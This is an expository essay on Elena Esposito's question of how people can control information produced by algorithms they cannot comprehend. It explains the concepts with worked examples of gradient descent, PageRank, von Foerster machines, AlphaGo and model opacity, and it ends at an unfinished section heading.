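# Controlling information produced by algorithms that people cannot comprehend

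## Esposito's question and the two senses of control

Learning algorithms are computer procedures that derive their rules from examples, so programmers don't have to write them. They are used to rank web pages, translate texts, complete sentences in emails, predict the shapes of proteins and run the chatbots of the 2020s. Their results are often useful, but commonly nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can explain how it produced a particular result. Whether people can control such systems, and in what sense, is a question for sociology and law as much as for computer science.

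In *Artificial Communication*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2022) argues that what matters socially about algorithms is that people get new information from them, whether or not the programs think. She writes in the introduction that people often cannot reconstruct how this information was produced, yet it is not arbitrary. It is completely controlled, but not by the processes of a human mind. She then asks, "How can we control this control, which for us can also be incomprehensible?" She considers this the real challenge posed by machine learning and big data.

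### What the terms mean

An algorithm is a clearly defined set of instructions, such as a method for sorting a list, and need not involve a computer. An essay in Eurozine on the long history of incomprehensible software illustrates how an ordinary algorithm differs from a learning one, using a Twitter bot that its writer programmed in 2008. The bot had to ignore spammers, so the code scored each account on a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether at least 18 of its 20 most recent tweets included a link, whether none of those tweets was a reply, and whether its description contained words like "free" or "credit". Each yes added a point and each no subtracted one, and an account with three or more points counted as a spammer. The writer chose the questions, the value of each answer and the threshold, and could have defended every choice to an angry user.

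A learning version might keep the same questions but leave open how much each one counts. It starts with random weights for the questions and sorts some accounts that people have already labelled as spam or not spam. When it sorts accounts wrongly, the procedure adjusts the weights and tries again. Once it does well enough, it sorts accounts nobody has labelled. These adjustable numbers are called parameters, and together they determine how the finished program, usually called a model, turns an input into an output. The spam filter would have only a handful of parameters, whereas large language models have billions.

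Esposito remarks in a note that the word "algorithm" has changed its meaning. Executing an algorithm meant calculating a result in older artificial intelligence, but in machine learning it means tuning a system. People who complain that nobody understands "the algorithm" usually mean the tuned model rather than the tuning procedure, which may fit on a page of a textbook.

Such a model is a black box to anyone who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Whether a system is a black box therefore depends on the observer. The hand-written spam filter was a black box to its users but clear to the person who wrote it. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps for any reason, such as secrecy, lack of training or the system's size. Nearly everyone lives with some opacity. As the Eurozine essay points out, even someone who understood all of a system's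 software, down to the lowest level, would still face opaque hardware.

Sociologists use two more words in the question, "information" and "contingency", more strictly than people do in ordinary speech. Data are mere differences, and they become information when somebody interprets them in a context, a distinction for which Esposito cites the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. A page in an unknown script is full of differences, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Information therefore depends on the observer, and the same output can inform one person and not another. Something is contingent when it is neither necessary nor impossible, so that it could have been otherwise. A friend's advice is contingent in this sense, but the time on a watch is not, because all working watches show the same time. If the time on a watch surprises its owner, he concludes that the watch is broken.

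### The claims in the passage

That the information is not random is the easiest of her claims to accept. She opens the book with a journalist who tried Smart Compose, the feature of Gmail that suggests how a sentence might end. The suggestions fitted his style so well that he found himself learning from them what he could have wanted to write, which he disliked. Random strings of words do not have this effect on anyone. What users want from such a program is an output that they could not have predicted and that still suits their request. Esposito gives the case of Cozmo, a toy robot whose behaviour had to be unpredictable without being simply random, since otherwise it would be no fun. (Where the unpredictability comes from is a separate matter. She traces it to the behaviour of other users and calls it "virtual contingency".)

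She next claims that the information is "completely controlled". Her meaning is clearer in her first chapter, where she writes that these machines follow a "completely determined" course even when nobody can foresee the outcome. Chatbots usually pick each next word using a random draw, so the same question can get different answers. But the model sets the odds, and rerunning it with the same random numbers should give the same answer, apart from minor hardware effects. Her claim therefore still holds for chatbots if the random numbers count as part of the input.

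The control is also not that of a human mind. Nobody knew a learning algorithm's answer in advance or decided how to produce it. A watch also runs without anyone's thoughts, but somebody decided how it should calculate the time. People still contribute to the algorithm's results in at least three ways, according to Esposito (2025) in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*: they produce the training data, tune the system's behaviour, and provide feedback through their reactions. They bring their prejudices with them. She argues that the harder part of algorithmic bias lies in the uncoordinated input of billions of people and devices, and less in the programmers' values. It is therefore defensible to say that no person decided on a particular result, but not that no person influenced it.

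The last claim in the passage is that people "often" cannot reconstruct how the information arose. On the same page, Esposito makes a much stronger claim, that no human mind, or combination of human minds, could reproduce these processes, much less understand them. She gives no evidence for this there, and it is partly an empirical matter, since researchers who take models apart may or may not manage to understand them. Her question does not depend on the stronger claim, because it arises as soon as some results matter to people and nobody can reconstruct them in time to act.

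Esposito adds in a note that having the results under control obviously does not mean that they are correct or neutral, or that people should accept them without criticism. In feedback processes, for example, the outcome can be harmful even when control is present. Human control is no guarantee of success either, she writes, "nor even of rationality". Putting a person back in charge would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. A committee that approves loans by hand can be unfair, and inconsistent from one week to the next. Human control may be desirable for other reasons, such as having somebody who answers for the decision, but its quality needs checking just as the machine's does.

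### Determination and steering

The phrase "control this control" sounds paradoxical because it uses "control" in two senses. Esposito does not separate them, but doing so makes her question much easier to handle.

In the first sense, determination, a procedure and its data fix the output. The algorithm's output is "completely controlled" in this sense, which requires no purpose and no supervisor. The slope of a hill determines the path of a ball in the same way. In the second sense, steering, someone compares the output with what is wanted and can correct it. A driver steers a car, and an editor steers a newspaper without writing every line.

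With these two words, Esposito's question becomes how people can steer a process when they cannot follow what determines its results. This may be difficult, but it is not paradoxical. It would be paradoxical only if the second "control" also meant determination, so that people had to determine each result themselves, and people who could do that would not need the algorithm.

There is good reason to think she means steering. In the conclusion of the book, Esposito discusses a program that learned to predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins from known cases, without producing any theory that a physicist could read. She asks whether the point is to have machines that think like physicists, or to find a way to use their results and "control possible errors or undesired effects". In her 2025 article, she restates the problem for chatbots and image generators and changes the object of control,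 asking how people can control the *results* of algorithms that work incomprehensibly and are inevitably biased.

A thermostat shows the difference between the two senses in a device that people understand. It turns the heating on according to the room's temperature and the dial's setting. The householder steers when she feels cold, decides that 19 degrees is too low, and turns the dial. The thermostat also steers in a small way, by comparing the room's temperature with the setting, but she judges whether the setting is right. She has probably never looked inside it, and on an ordinary day she doesn't need to. She holds the second kind of control in reserve. If the heating malfunctions, she can open the casing, or call somebody who can, and find out which part caused the problem.

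The user of a learned model can also compare and correct. She can reject a translation and ask for another, and the developer can retrain the model on different examples. But when steering fails, there may be nobody who understands the mechanism well enough to step in, because the model has more parameters than anyone can read through, and none is labeled with its purpose. As with the thermostat, people routinely steer mechanisms they don't understand. Understanding may still be needed, though, since in familiar cases somebody could usually supply it when steering failed.

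This also explains what Esposito means when she writes that the designers of such systems aim for "a controlled lack of control". They want to build unpredictable machines in a controlled way. They give up fixing the particular outcome, which is the whole attraction, but hope to keep the ability to judge and correct what comes out. In an earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Communication?*, Esposito (2017) writes that "the goal is to control the lack of control" and credits the idea to her 1997 essay *Risiko und Computer: Das Problem der Kontrolle* ("Risk and computers: the problem of control"). Her question is therefore some fifteen years older than the deep learning systems to which she now applies it.

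### Wiener and Weizenbaum

It appears even earlier in the work of others. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, gave a lecture on the subject in December 1959. In the version published in *Science* the following May, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacks the belief, which he met everywhere among the public, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain open to human interference.

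Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple version gives fixed weights to factors such as piece mobility and the pieces gained or lost, and picks the move with the highest total. The learning version stops from time to time to search the record of past games for the weights that would have best distinguished wins from losses. It then plays on with these new weights, which today would be called parameters. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they escape the "completely effective control" of their maker.

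He allowed that people may in principle be able to comprehend every element of such a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he worried about the delay. A machine works faster than people can analyse it, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", much as a driver may hit the wall before finding the brake. This claim is more modest than the bold version of Esposito's and harder to refute, because it would hold even if somebody eventually explained every result.

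Wiener also wrote that human action is feedback action. To steer a machine, people need both a means of changing its course and the information to know when to use it. He compared people who lack that information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their own bodies. On this view, an off switch alone is not enough, because people also need to know when to use it.

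Some of his cases involve no mystery about the mechanism. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity might understand every step of production, yet go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another case, the measure of success is wrong. If the rules for winning a war game differ from what a country actually wants, a machine trained on the game may win on points at the cost of national survival. So understanding a machine is not enough to steer it, whether or not such understanding is necessary.

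Others soon described incomprehension as normal, and several of them were not thinking of machine learning. Eurozine cites the writer Stanisław Lem, who in 1964 expected cybernetics to produce devices whose structure nobody would understand, and the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, who in 1967 pointed to large programs with many authors. Minsky observed that the saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do is wrong for such programs, because "there isn't any one programmer".

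The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to this problem, and the Eurozine essay quotes from it at length. He wrote that teams build large systems over many years, and that by the time the systems are in use, most of the original programmers have left and no person or small group still understands their inner workings. He thought that what Wiener had described as a possibility had by then become reality. The programs were small by later standards. In 1987 he doubted that anyone could ever properly comprehend Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, a fifth of what an average iPhone app contained in 2013.

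Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can know the criteria behind decisions that rest on such a system, and that the system becomes immune to change because any substantial modification is likely to break it. The second consequence makes steering harder, because people may see that a result is wrong, and have the time and authority to act, but still not dare to touch the program. Unlike the householder with her dial, they are less able to correct the system because they don't understand its mechanism. It is less clear how far this applies to learned models, because developers can often retrain a model without knowing which of its parameters caused the error.

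Weizenbaum's systems differ in another way from those that trouble Esposito. Somebody wrote each line of his programs, presumably for a reason, even if that person later left and the reason was lost. The explanation of a result had therefore once existed in people's heads, though in scattered pieces. For Wiener's checkers program, part of the explanation was never in anyone's head, because nobody chose the weights. People did choose the short list of factors to be weighted, but in many current systems training produces the factors too.

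## How a learning system produces information that nobody put into it

Wiener's checkers program found its weights by searching the record of its past games. Most learning algorithms now use gradient descent, which corrects the parameters a little at a time. Each correction takes only simple arithmetic, and even a model with a single parameter can end up with a number nobody gave it.

### Training a single parameter

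Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a parameter w, so its prediction is w·x. It has one example to learn from, an input of 2 whose correct answer, called the target, is 6. The programmer arbitrarily sets w to 1 at the start, so the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. Programmers often measure the error by squaring this difference, which gives 16.

The procedure then works out which way to move w. In this example the error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8w − 24. At w = 1 the slope is −16, so the error falls as w rises. The procedure multiplies the slope by a step size the programmer has picked, say 0.05, and moves w by the resulting 0.8 in the direction that lowers the error, from 1 to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6, and the squared error has dropped to 5.76. At 1.8 the slope is −9.6, so the next step is 0.48 and brings w to 2.28. Each step covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance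 to 3, and after ten steps w is about 2.99.

Nobody entered the value 3, but it follows from the example, the form of the model and the measure of error, all of which people supplied. In this case anybody could have found it by dividing 6 by 2, but a second example makes the parameter harder to trace. If the second example has input 1 and target 4, it would give w = 4 on its own, so no single value fits both examples. The total squared error is smallest at w = 3.2, which fits neither example exactly and cannot be traced to either one alone.

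Some of the programmer's choices have effects that are easy to overlook. With a step size of 0.25 and only the original example, w alternates between 1 and 5 forever. The form of the model matters even when training goes well. Once w has reached 3, the model answers 15 to an input of 5, which was not in its data. A model that adds 4 would also turn 2 into 6, but it would answer 9 to an input of 5. The example doesn't determine which answer is right. The model gives 15 because somebody decided that it should multiply, probably without considering the input 5.

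Developers train a language model by the same method, with text as the source of examples. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. If a sentence in the training text continues with "mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.1, the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.2, it would be about 1.6. Backpropagation computes the slope of the error for each of the model's billions of parameters, and the training program then adjusts each one slightly. The developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Afterwards, they usually train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output.

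Nobody tells such a model that "mat" is a noun or that Paris is in France. Parameters that reflect such regularities predict the text better, so training moves towards them. Unlike the checkers program, a language model gets no list of factors from people. It computes many intermediate quantities between input and output. Training determines what each one responds to, and they have no names because nobody planned them.

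### Other people's choices

Gradient descent explains how the numbers come about, but not why the results should interest or surprise anyone. Esposito looks for the reason in the data. An algorithm follows its program and has no options to choose among, so it isn't contingent itself. But it can rework the differences that people make, knowingly or not, when they write, link, click or buy. She calls this virtual contingency.

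Esposito contrasts this with the robotic toys that the psychologist Sherry Turkle studied. A child who talks to a robotic seal supplies the meaning herself. In the 2017 version of the argument, Esposito compares such a toy to a mirror, in which people can see themselves from an unfamiliar angle but don't meet anyone else.

The same article also describes the card index of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose theory of communication it builds on. Over several decades, Luhmann filled a box with notes that referred to one another. When he looked something up, the network of references produced answers that differed from what he had stored, and they surprised him. Every thought in the box had been his, but the combinations were new to him. A system can therefore produce information that nobody put into it without learning or a computer, as long as it has enough material and enough connections.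 A learning algorithm draws its material from millions of people instead of one.

Esposito's main example is PageRank, the 1998 method behind Google's search engine. Earlier search services relied on experts to sort pages by content. PageRank used links instead, since people tend to link to pages they find worthwhile. A link counts for more if it comes from an important page, and a page is important if important pages link to it. Esposito calls this definition "openly circular", but each page's importance can still be calculated from it.

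In a web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, so A passes half to B and half to C, B passes everything to C, and C passes everything to A. (The full method also accounts for readers who jump to a page at random, a correction called damping, which this example ignores.) If each page starts with a rank of one third, then after one round A has 0.33, B has 0.17 and C has 0.5. After another round the figures are 0.5, 0.17 and 0.33. They fluctuate over further rounds before settling at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. Another round then changes nothing, because A receives C's 0.4, B receives half of A's 0.4, and C receives the other half plus B's 0.2.

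A ties with C, although two pages link to C and only one links to A, because C passes its whole rank to A. Neither the pages' owners nor the people who wrote the rule chose this result, and the people who wrote the rule had never seen these pages. Yet anyone can work out by hand why it happened and what would have changed it. If the owner of B added a link to A, A would rise to 0.44 and C would fall to 0.33, even if C's owner did nothing.

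The three pages therefore show that a result can be unplanned and still perfectly comprehensible, although Esposito tends to present the two conditions together, as information that nobody had in mind and nobody can reconstruct. If people can't follow a result, the reason must be something other than the absence of a plan, and an obvious candidate is the size of the calculation. By the time of her book, Google said it used more than two hundred signals, including the freshness of a page and the user's region, and nobody could check that ranking by hand.

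Later systems also learn from how people react to them. According to Esposito, Google asks "did you mean …?" mainly to collect these reactions, because every user who accepts or ignores the suggested spelling supplies another example. People's searches modify the algorithm, which then affects what they find next time. Esposito says that programmers design only the algorithm's ability to modify itself. That description fits this feedback loop better than it fits the original PageRank, whose rule stayed the same while the links changed.

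In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, a 2021 reply to commentators, Esposito concludes that algorithms cannot perform without bias, because they depend on user behaviour, which is inevitably biased. This is too sweeping if it means that every correction makes the algorithms perform worse. A search engine works better when it disregards links bought by spammers, even though it then reflects the existing web less accurately.

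### How much of it is chance

Esposito says the information is "not random at all", but developers use random numbers at several points, and those numbers can affect the output.

Developers give a network's parameters random starting values because identical ones would receive identical corrections and never develop different functions. Often the starting values hardly affect the result. In the example with the target 6, w approaches 3 whether it starts at 1 or −10. The starting values matter when more than one result would fit the data.

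A spam filter might look at two features of an account, many links and the word "free", and add up the weights of those that are present. In the training data the two features always occur together, and the filter should give accounts with both a score of 2. If both weights start at 0, every correction raises them equally and they end at 1 and 1. If the weight for links starts at 1 and the weight for "free" at 0, they end at 1.5 and 0.5. Both versions are perfect on the training data. But an account that has many links and doesn't use the word "free" scores 1 in the first version and 1.5 in the second. With a threshold of 1.2, only the second version labels the account as spam, so the label depends on the random starting weights.

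The order of the examples also affects the result. Suppose w starts at 1 and receives one correction from each of the two examples above, the input 2 with target 6 and the input 1 with target 4. Then w ends at 2.02 if the input 2 comes first and at 1.98 if the input 1 comes first. In this case, further training with ever smaller steps makes the difference disappear. But a large network can reach a low error with many different sets of parameters, and small early differences can change which set it reaches.

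Chance also affects each word a chatbot picks. Suppose that after "The cat" the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.6, "lay" 0.3 and "slept" 0.1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "sat" if it is below 0.6, "lay" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "slept" otherwise. In a thousand draws, "sat" will come up about 600 times, and words outside the list will never come up.

Esposito's claim holds to the extent that the results depend systematically on the data and the goal of training. If the target in the first example were 8 instead of 6, w would approach 4 from any starting value. A chatbot trained on French text will answer in French whatever the random numbers are. But this dependence describes the results in general and doesn't guarantee that there is a reason for each one. If the owner of the blocked account were told exactly how the filter reached its verdict,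 the explanation would include a number that a computer had drawn at random.

### Machines that change as people use them

Training also changes the machine, so that the same input no longer gives the same output as before. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster had a term for devices of this kind. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, so a list of inputs and outputs describes it completely, as in the diagram of his that Fischer (2014) reproduces. In a non-trivial machine the output also depends on an internal state, and the inputs change the state. A machine with two buttons and two states is enough:

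| Internal state | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| I | gives 0, moves to II | gives 1, stays in I |
| II | gives 1, moves to I | gives 0, stays in II |

If the machine starts in state I and someone presses B, A, B, it outputs 1, 0, 0. Button B gave 1 the first time and 0 the second, although nothing visible had changed. Anyone who has the table can predict every output, but an observer who assumes the machine is trivial will wrongly conclude that it is faulty or random.

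Von Foerster liked to illustrate this with an actual box. In the blog post *Anecdotes* (2013), Stuart Umpleby recalls it as an aluminium case with two switches and two lights, built by the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Pressing one of the switches changed the configuration inside. After building the box, Ashby is said to have spent many hours trying to work out how it operated from the switches and the lights. Von Foerster's point, which Esposito applies to learning algorithms, is that such machines are "synthetically determined", because somebody built them to work in a certain way, yet "analytically indeterminable" for an observer who has only their behaviour to go by.

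The usual argument for the second half of this is the number of possible machines. A builder specifies a machine by filling in a table that gives an output and a next state for each combination of input and state. With |X| inputs, |Y| outputs and |Z| states, the table has |X||Z| cells and each can be filled in |Y||Z| ways, so there are (|Y||Z|)^(|X||Z|) possible tables. For the two-button machine this is 4^4, or 256. With four inputs, four outputs and four states it is 16^16, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer that tested a million tables per second would need nearly 600,000 years to get through them. There are only 256 trivial machines with four inputs and four outputs (4^4).

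The difficulty of working out the table comes more from the hidden state than from the number of possible tables. Many of the tables describe the same behaviour with the states renamed, and every output rules out a large share of those that remain, so nobody has to try them one at a time. An observer who could see the state as well as the output would know the whole table after seeing each of its 16 cells used once.

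In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about such a machine by pressing buttons. According to the University of Auckland page *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, he proved that a machine can exist for which some experiment can tell apart any given pair of states, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. The page compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can measure both the position and the velocity of an electron exactly.

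A machine simpler than Moore's own shows how this can happen. It has three states, and pressing either button puts it into state I. Button A gives 1 if the machine was in state III and 0 otherwise. Button B gives 1 if it was in state II and 0 otherwise. Suppose the machine starts in state I, but the experimenter doesn't know this. If he presses A, he gets a 0, which rules out III but not II. Because the press also puts the machine into state I, no later press can show whether it started in II. If he presses B first, he can't rule out III. With two copies of the machine in the same state, he could press A on one and B on the other to identify that state.

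Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it beforehand. However long he tests it, a machine with more states could have behaved the same way so far but behave differently later. If he knows an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can identify it, though it may take hopelessly long. "Analytically indeterminable" is therefore too strong as a general description. Whether an observer can identify a machine depends on what he already knows about it, whether he can copy or reset it, and how much time he has.

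These conditions matter for learning algorithms because such algorithms only partly fit von Foerster's definition. They fit it well during training, when each example changes the parameters and so changes the response to later examples. A recommendation service that updates itself after every click also fits. But developers usually fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, and conversations do not change them. The same question can get a different answer later in a conversation because the model receives the whole conversation so far as its input. The text serves as the internal state, and the user can see most of it. Opening a new conversation resets the machine, unless the product stores memories of its users. Users can open as many conversations as they like, which gives them the copies that Moore's experimenter lacked.

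Seen in this way, a released model is close to a trivial machine whose outputs are probabilities, though the table matching its inputs to outputs is too long to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different inputs of ten tokens, and real inputs are often far longer. Esposito argues that learning makes algorithms "inherently non-trivial" and that this makes their opacity new. But a model doesn't become easier to follow when it stops learning. Non-triviality explains why a search engine's results change from week to week, but the opacity of a model with fixed parameters must have another explanation.

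### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a board to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where commentators thought no strong player would. One of them said, "It was not a human move." AlphaGo won the game and the match. Go players who later studied the move came to find it brilliant and changed their own play.

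Lee won only the fourth game. Its turning point was his move 78, which admirers called "the touch of God" and to which Esposito gives odds of 1 in 10,000. In her interpretation, he found it after rethinking his strategy in light of move 37, using his intelligence to learn from a machine that has none. The two games were three days apart, and the connection is hard to prove. The program's influence on other professionals is better documented. Esposito mentions the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017 and said that it had changed how top players play.

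AlphaGo first trained on games that amateurs had played on an internet server, then improved by playing millions of games against itself. This second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward for success, here a win, and training makes the moves that led to it more probable. AlphaGo combined its trained networks with a search through possible continuations, including the opponent's likely replies, so Esposito is not quite right to infer that it had no strategy, made no predictions and did not take its opponent's perspective into account. The developers later said that the network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo found the move through self-play and search instead.

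Esposito concludes from the match that no algorithm, however well it learns, "can generate possibilities that are not implicit in the data supplied". In her view, people have to create the contingency, and algorithms can only process it in unprecedented ways. The quoted sentence had already appeared in her article of August 2017, where she credits the idea to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Two months later DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had the rules of Go but no human games to learn from. It began with random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. In a note in her book, Esposito acknowledges that AlphaGo Zero needs no data from human players, but she leaves the conclusion in the main text unchanged.

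A much smaller game shows how self-play can find something that no person supplied. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose there are four stones left and the program plays both sides at random. If it takes one stone and leaves three, it wins 75 per cent of the time. If it takes two and leaves two, it wins 50 per cent of the time. Reinforcement therefore makes the program take one stone more often. As both sides improve, the difference grows, until leaving three stones always wins and leaving two always loses. In longer games, the program will learn the winning strategy, which is to leave a multiple of three whenever it can, without being told it or seeing any games but its own.

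Whether this refutes Esposito depends on what "implicit" means. The winning strategy follows from the rules, just as the 3 in the training example followed from 2 and 6. If everything that follows from the rules is implicit, her sentence is true of AlphaGo Zero, but it does not distinguish algorithms from people. It is also true of Lee Sedol, since move 78 was legal and its merits followed from the rules. If the sentence means that algorithms can only rework what people have done before, it does make that distinction, but AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample. Virtual contingency then describes one source of new information, the behaviour of other people. Another source is the consequences of a set of rules, which a program can explore without being connected to the web.

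Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are complete and the program can always determine who has won. But by 2025, developers were also using reinforcement learning on a large scale for language models. They give the model mathematical or programming problems whose answers another program can check, have it attempt each one many times, and adjust its parameters to make text like that in the successful attempts more probable. Such systems can produce mathematical proofs that no person has written.

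This is a harder test for Esposito's claim, because the model has learned from human text before the reinforcement begins. The training may only bring out what was already there. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, there is about a 6 per cent chance that 64 attempts will include a success, which training can then make more frequent. If the model practically never solves the problem, there is no success to reinforce, so in that sense the method depends on what human writing has made likely.

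But training changes the odds that human writing set. Once it has made one useful step common, the model more often tries combining that step with another rare one. Some of these attempts succeed, and training can reinforce them too. After many rounds, the model may regularly produce solutions that it would almost never have reached at the start, just as the program with the pile of stones developed a skill it did not begin with. These solutions were always possible, as a defender of Esposito could point out, because the model gave every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. But the same is true of a random typewriter, and nobody would say that it already contains the proofs.

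## Why people cannot follow how a result was produced

Even after a language model stops changing, its developers cannot follow how it arrives at an answer. *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) gives three reasons why people find algorithms opaque: companies and governments keep them secret, most people lack the training to read code, and learned calculations do not match the way people reason.

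### Secrecy, training and mismatch

Suppose a company blocks a user's account because a model classified her messages as fraud, and refuses to say more. A court could order the company to publish the model. The code that runs a large model is fairly short, but 100 billion parameters would fill 20 million pages at 5,000 numbers per page. The model would no longer be secret, though the company might still hide the training data.

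If the user cannot read code, she can take a course or hire an expert. The expert can confirm that the program turns her messages into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the products. He can also repeat the calculation and get the same verdict. But he can't tell her what in her messages looked like fraud. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on algorithmic accountability, warns that people sometimes mistake seeing a system for knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

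A mismatch remains between how a model reaches a result and how people reason. Training keeps any combination of parameters that lowers the error, whether or not it corresponds to an idea a person would use. A human moderator might look for a request for money or a false name, while the model may add up thousands of slight statistical differences, none of which anyone would accept as a reason on its own.

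The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity itself. It treats the mismatch she describes as a variant of an older concept from the philosophy of science.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The concept of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives two definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

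Secrecy and lack of training produce opacity only in the weaker sense, because a user who does not know the relevant elements in January may know them by June. Humphreys thinks that most simulations are opaque in the stronger sense, because "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the processes". Esposito's boldest claim about algorithms is much the same.

Both definitions depend on what counts as relevant. Humphreys admits that this varies: one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If every multiplication is relevant, a pocket calculator working out a mortgage is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it, and calling it opaque is not very informative. If only the main reasons for a result are relevant, a model is opaque until someone can find them, which may never happen.

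### One answer at three levels

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

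Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The operator can record the model's version, the random numbers it used and the whole text it received, including any instructions the company placed before the question, but the user normally sees none of this. The record might show that the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.07, and that the random number was 0.93. This explains why this user got Sydney when most others would have got Canberra.

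The engineers wrote the code and can also say in which order the program multiplies and adds, but they don't know which parameters gave Sydney its 7 per cent. Creel points out that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms: the one that guides the training, which textbooks describe, and the one that the model has learned. Perhaps the learned algorithm favours the city that appears most often near the country's name, or perhaps the model has learned the right capital but the wording of the question sometimes interferes. The operator can't tell which from the record of the run. If he could, he could predict whether the model would also go wrong on Turkey, whose largest city isn't its capital either.

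Creel argues that people can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She shows what is at stake with the Large Hadron Collider, where the detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second and the software keeps about 100 of them. Physicists there were considering using neural networks to sort the collisions, and some called the idea "a nightmare". Even with a complete log of every run, the physicists would not know what the network treats as uninteresting, and they would have thrown away the collisions that might have shown them.

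### Six thousand years for one token

In a 2004 book, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that the obstacle is the number of steps, not their speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but people can read the log afterwards. Checking a long program by hand, however, could take more than a lifetime.

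A language model of standard design performs about two operations per parameter for each token: it multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the product to a running total. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need more than 6,300 years for one token and about 1.9 million years for an answer of 300 tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, but even if they used a twentieth, one token would take over 300 years.

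A million people sharing the work would need a little over two days per token, and eight billion would need 25 seconds if they could pass on their results without delay. So the claim that no combination of human minds could reproduce the process is literally false. Humphreys objects to this kind of argument and calls it "a philosophical fantasy" to ignore what people can do in practice. But even if eight billion people did the work, each would have done only 25 sums, and nobody would have any idea why the answer was Sydney.

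### Why more time would not be enough

Some very long calculations are easy to understand. Adding up a billion invoices by hand would take one person more than 30 years, but everybody knows what the total means and that raising any invoice by one euro raises the total by one euro. A short rule describes all the steps, so nobody has to follow them individually.

To find a comparable rule for a model, people would have to say what its parts do. The obvious parts are its units, also called neurons, each of which computes one of the intermediate quantities between input and output. If each unit responded to one feature of the text, such as its being in French, researchers could label the units one at a time. Usually a unit takes part in many features and each feature is spread over many units. Two units are enough to show how this can work:

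| Feature of the text | Effect on unit 1 | Effect on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is in French | +2 | +1 |
| It is about law | −2 | +1 |
| It asks a question | +1 | −3 |

Someone who watches only unit 2 sees a 1 for both a French text and a legal text, so they can't tell them apart. Watching only unit 1 doesn't identify French either, because it is positive for both French texts and questions. But a later part of the model can detect French by doubling unit 1's value and adding unit 2's. This gives 5 for a French text, −3 for a legal one and −1 for a question, so any total above zero means French. The test also works for a French legal text, where unit 1 is 0 and unit 2 is 2, giving a total of 2.

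Two units can therefore represent three features, but with occasional mistakes. The corresponding test for law subtracts twice the first unit's value from the second's. A legal text that asks a question gives values of −1 and −2, so the result is 0 and the test fails to detect the legal feature. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It is worthwhile when there are more useful features than units and most texts have only a few of the features at once.

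Unlike a reader of the table, the observer sees only the two units, not the list of features or their effects. A real model also has thousands of units in each of many layers. A feature that is useful for predicting text may not have a name in any language. More time to read the numbers would help the observer only if he knew which combinations to look at.

Researchers look for these combinations and for circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers looking for circuits generally assume that each of the smallest parts performs only one operation, which superposition makes doubtful. Researchers can also find different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis.

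### How hard it is to compute an explanation

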